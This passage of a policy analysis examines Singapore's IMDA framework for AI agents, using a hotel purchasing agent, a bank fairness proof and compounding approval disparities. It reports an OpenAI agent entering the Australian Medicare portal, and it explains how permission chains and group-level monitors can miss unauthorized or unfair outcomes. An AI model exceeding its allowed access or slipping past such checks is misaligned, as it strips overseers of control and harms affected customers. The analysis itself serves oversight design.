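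IMDA recommends a central register of agents and their permissions, but the register wouldn't list the chef's instruction. IMDA also gives "prompt refinements" as an example of a minor change that may need only a light review, but here such a change cancels the three-quote purchasing rule. A better model might follow the instruction more faithfully and make the problem worse, or it might notice the conflict and ask. It would be more dependable to put the rule in the purchasing system, where the chef can't change it.

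### When every check passes and the result is still unfair

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, who work at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander but write in their own names, argue that a bank can check each of its agents, find nothing wrong, and still discriminate against a group of customers. Under US fair-lending law, the bank's overall pattern of lending can matter, so it may not be protected even if every agent passes its check.

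Their proof uses two groups of loan applicants who are equally creditworthy. One group has short credit histories, which makes its members harder to assess. Each agent calculates a cautious score by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, and approves the loan if the score is high enough:

cautious score = estimated creditworthiness − (caution × uncertainty)

Suppose the estimates in both groups are spread evenly between 50 and 100, the caution factor is 1 and the pass mark is 60. With an uncertainty of 5 for long histories and 15 for short ones, applicants with long histories need an estimate of at least 65, and 70% of them pass. Applicants with short histories need at least 75, and only 50% pass. The bank checks whether two applicants with the same cautious score get the same decision. They always do, so every agent passes the check, even though the two groups' approval rates differ by 20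 percentage points.

The proof is correct but doesn't need several agents, because one agent using this formula would produce the same gap. The proof shows that a consistency check doesn't guarantee equal outcomes. Comparing each agent's approval rates by group would have revealed the problem. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call the result "deliberately modest" and don't present it as a general proof about groups of agents.

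Even this better check can miss a disparity that grows across a sequence of agents. Suppose a bank requires the lower group's approval rate to be at least 80% of the higher group's. Three agents screen each application in turn, and each agent passes 90% of one group and 80% of the other. Each agent's ratio is about 89%, so each meets the requirement. But if their decisions are independent, 72.9% of the first group and only 51.2% of the second pass all three. The overall ratio is about 70%, below the bank's 80% minimum.

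De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues describe how individually valid permissions can combine to allow an unauthorized chain of actions, as in the company that gave one agent all three payment credentials. They also describe outcomes for which no agent or owner can be held responsible.

One proposal is to measure the behavior of the whole group of agents. One of its indicators compares the observed pattern of behavior with an expected one. It is 1 when the two match exactly and 0 when they don't overlap at all, and a fall could trigger a reduction in the agents' authority. In one simulation, this monitoring gave a warning earlier than waiting for a prohibited outcome would have, but its developers constructed the scenario themselves and don't claim that it works in a real bank. If the expected pattern comes from past lending that was already unfair, the indicator could stay at 1 while the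 unfairness continues.

A cautious agent may rank a new linen supplier below an established one of the same quality because the new one has few past orders. IMDA lists biased vendor selection as a risk and recommends testing agents together. But the four things it suggests testing for (task completion, policy compliance, tool use and robustness) don't include whether outcomes differ between groups. A hotel deploying the agent could add that check by counting every quarter how many new suppliers applied and how many got an order. A better model could help only if there is more evidence about the new supplier to find.

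### What the case studies can't tell us about compliance

Sixty companies gave IMDA feedback on the framework, which shows interest but not that they follow it. The framework's case studies are mostly companies' own accounts of what they set up, with little about how well it worked. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in license costs, and Cyber Sierra says its agent cut a 100-hour questionnaire task to 15 minutes, but neither gives an error rate. The tests by Google and the Singapore agencies are more useful because their results include failures.

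The Deloitte survey mentioned earlier isn't conclusive either, because respondents graded their own companies. A public body could get better evidence by sampling companies and asking each for a list of its agents, the name of the person responsible for each, and the full record of one recent purchase. A company that couldn't produce these within a week would have trouble claiming that it follows the framework, regardless of its policy.

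### Paperwork or preparation

Critics of such frameworks worry that companies will write policies without changing their agents. Koch and Wellbrock's finding about standards supports this concern. A hotel could adopt a least-privilege policy, appoint an AI committee and still give its agent an unlimited company card. Because the framework is voluntary, nobody would necessarily check. IMDA partly addresses this by recommending that companies enforce limits in software. That goes further than many policies do, but IMDA can't make companies follow the recommendation.

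A company can't assign responsibility calmly in the middle of an accident. Knight Capital's staff had no incident procedure to follow, and OpenAI and Services Australia had no agreed emergency contact. In both cases, a single page of instructions written in advance might have helped.

The documents are probably best judged by whether anybody acts differently because of them. A risk assessment is of little use if nobody reads it after the launch. A duty manager's instructions for stopping the agent are useful if they work, which the hotel can test with a drill. At 2 a.m. on an ordinary night, somebody asks the duty manager to stop the agent and find its open orders. If that takes five minutes, the arrangement is probably good. If the manager has to wake three people to find the password, the company has found a problem before a real emergency.

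Naming a responsible person can also just give the company someone to blame. If a head of purchasing has to approve 200 orders a day but can't change the agent's limits or switch it off, they are formally accountable but have little control. The company should give that person the authority to suspend the agent or reduce its workload, even when a department complains about late deliveries.

Singapore may eventually go beyond voluntary advice for some uses. After an OpenAI agent entered the Australian Medicare portal, Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How told parliament in October that existing rules and guidelines apply to agents and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them (*Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026)). The government is also studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying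 stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). In November, during a debate about a national digital identity system, it told parliament that it was working with industry, regulators and other countries on safeguards and standards for agents (AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026)). A digital identity system could help a supplier check whom an agent represents, but the hotel would still have to decide how much linen the agent may buy.
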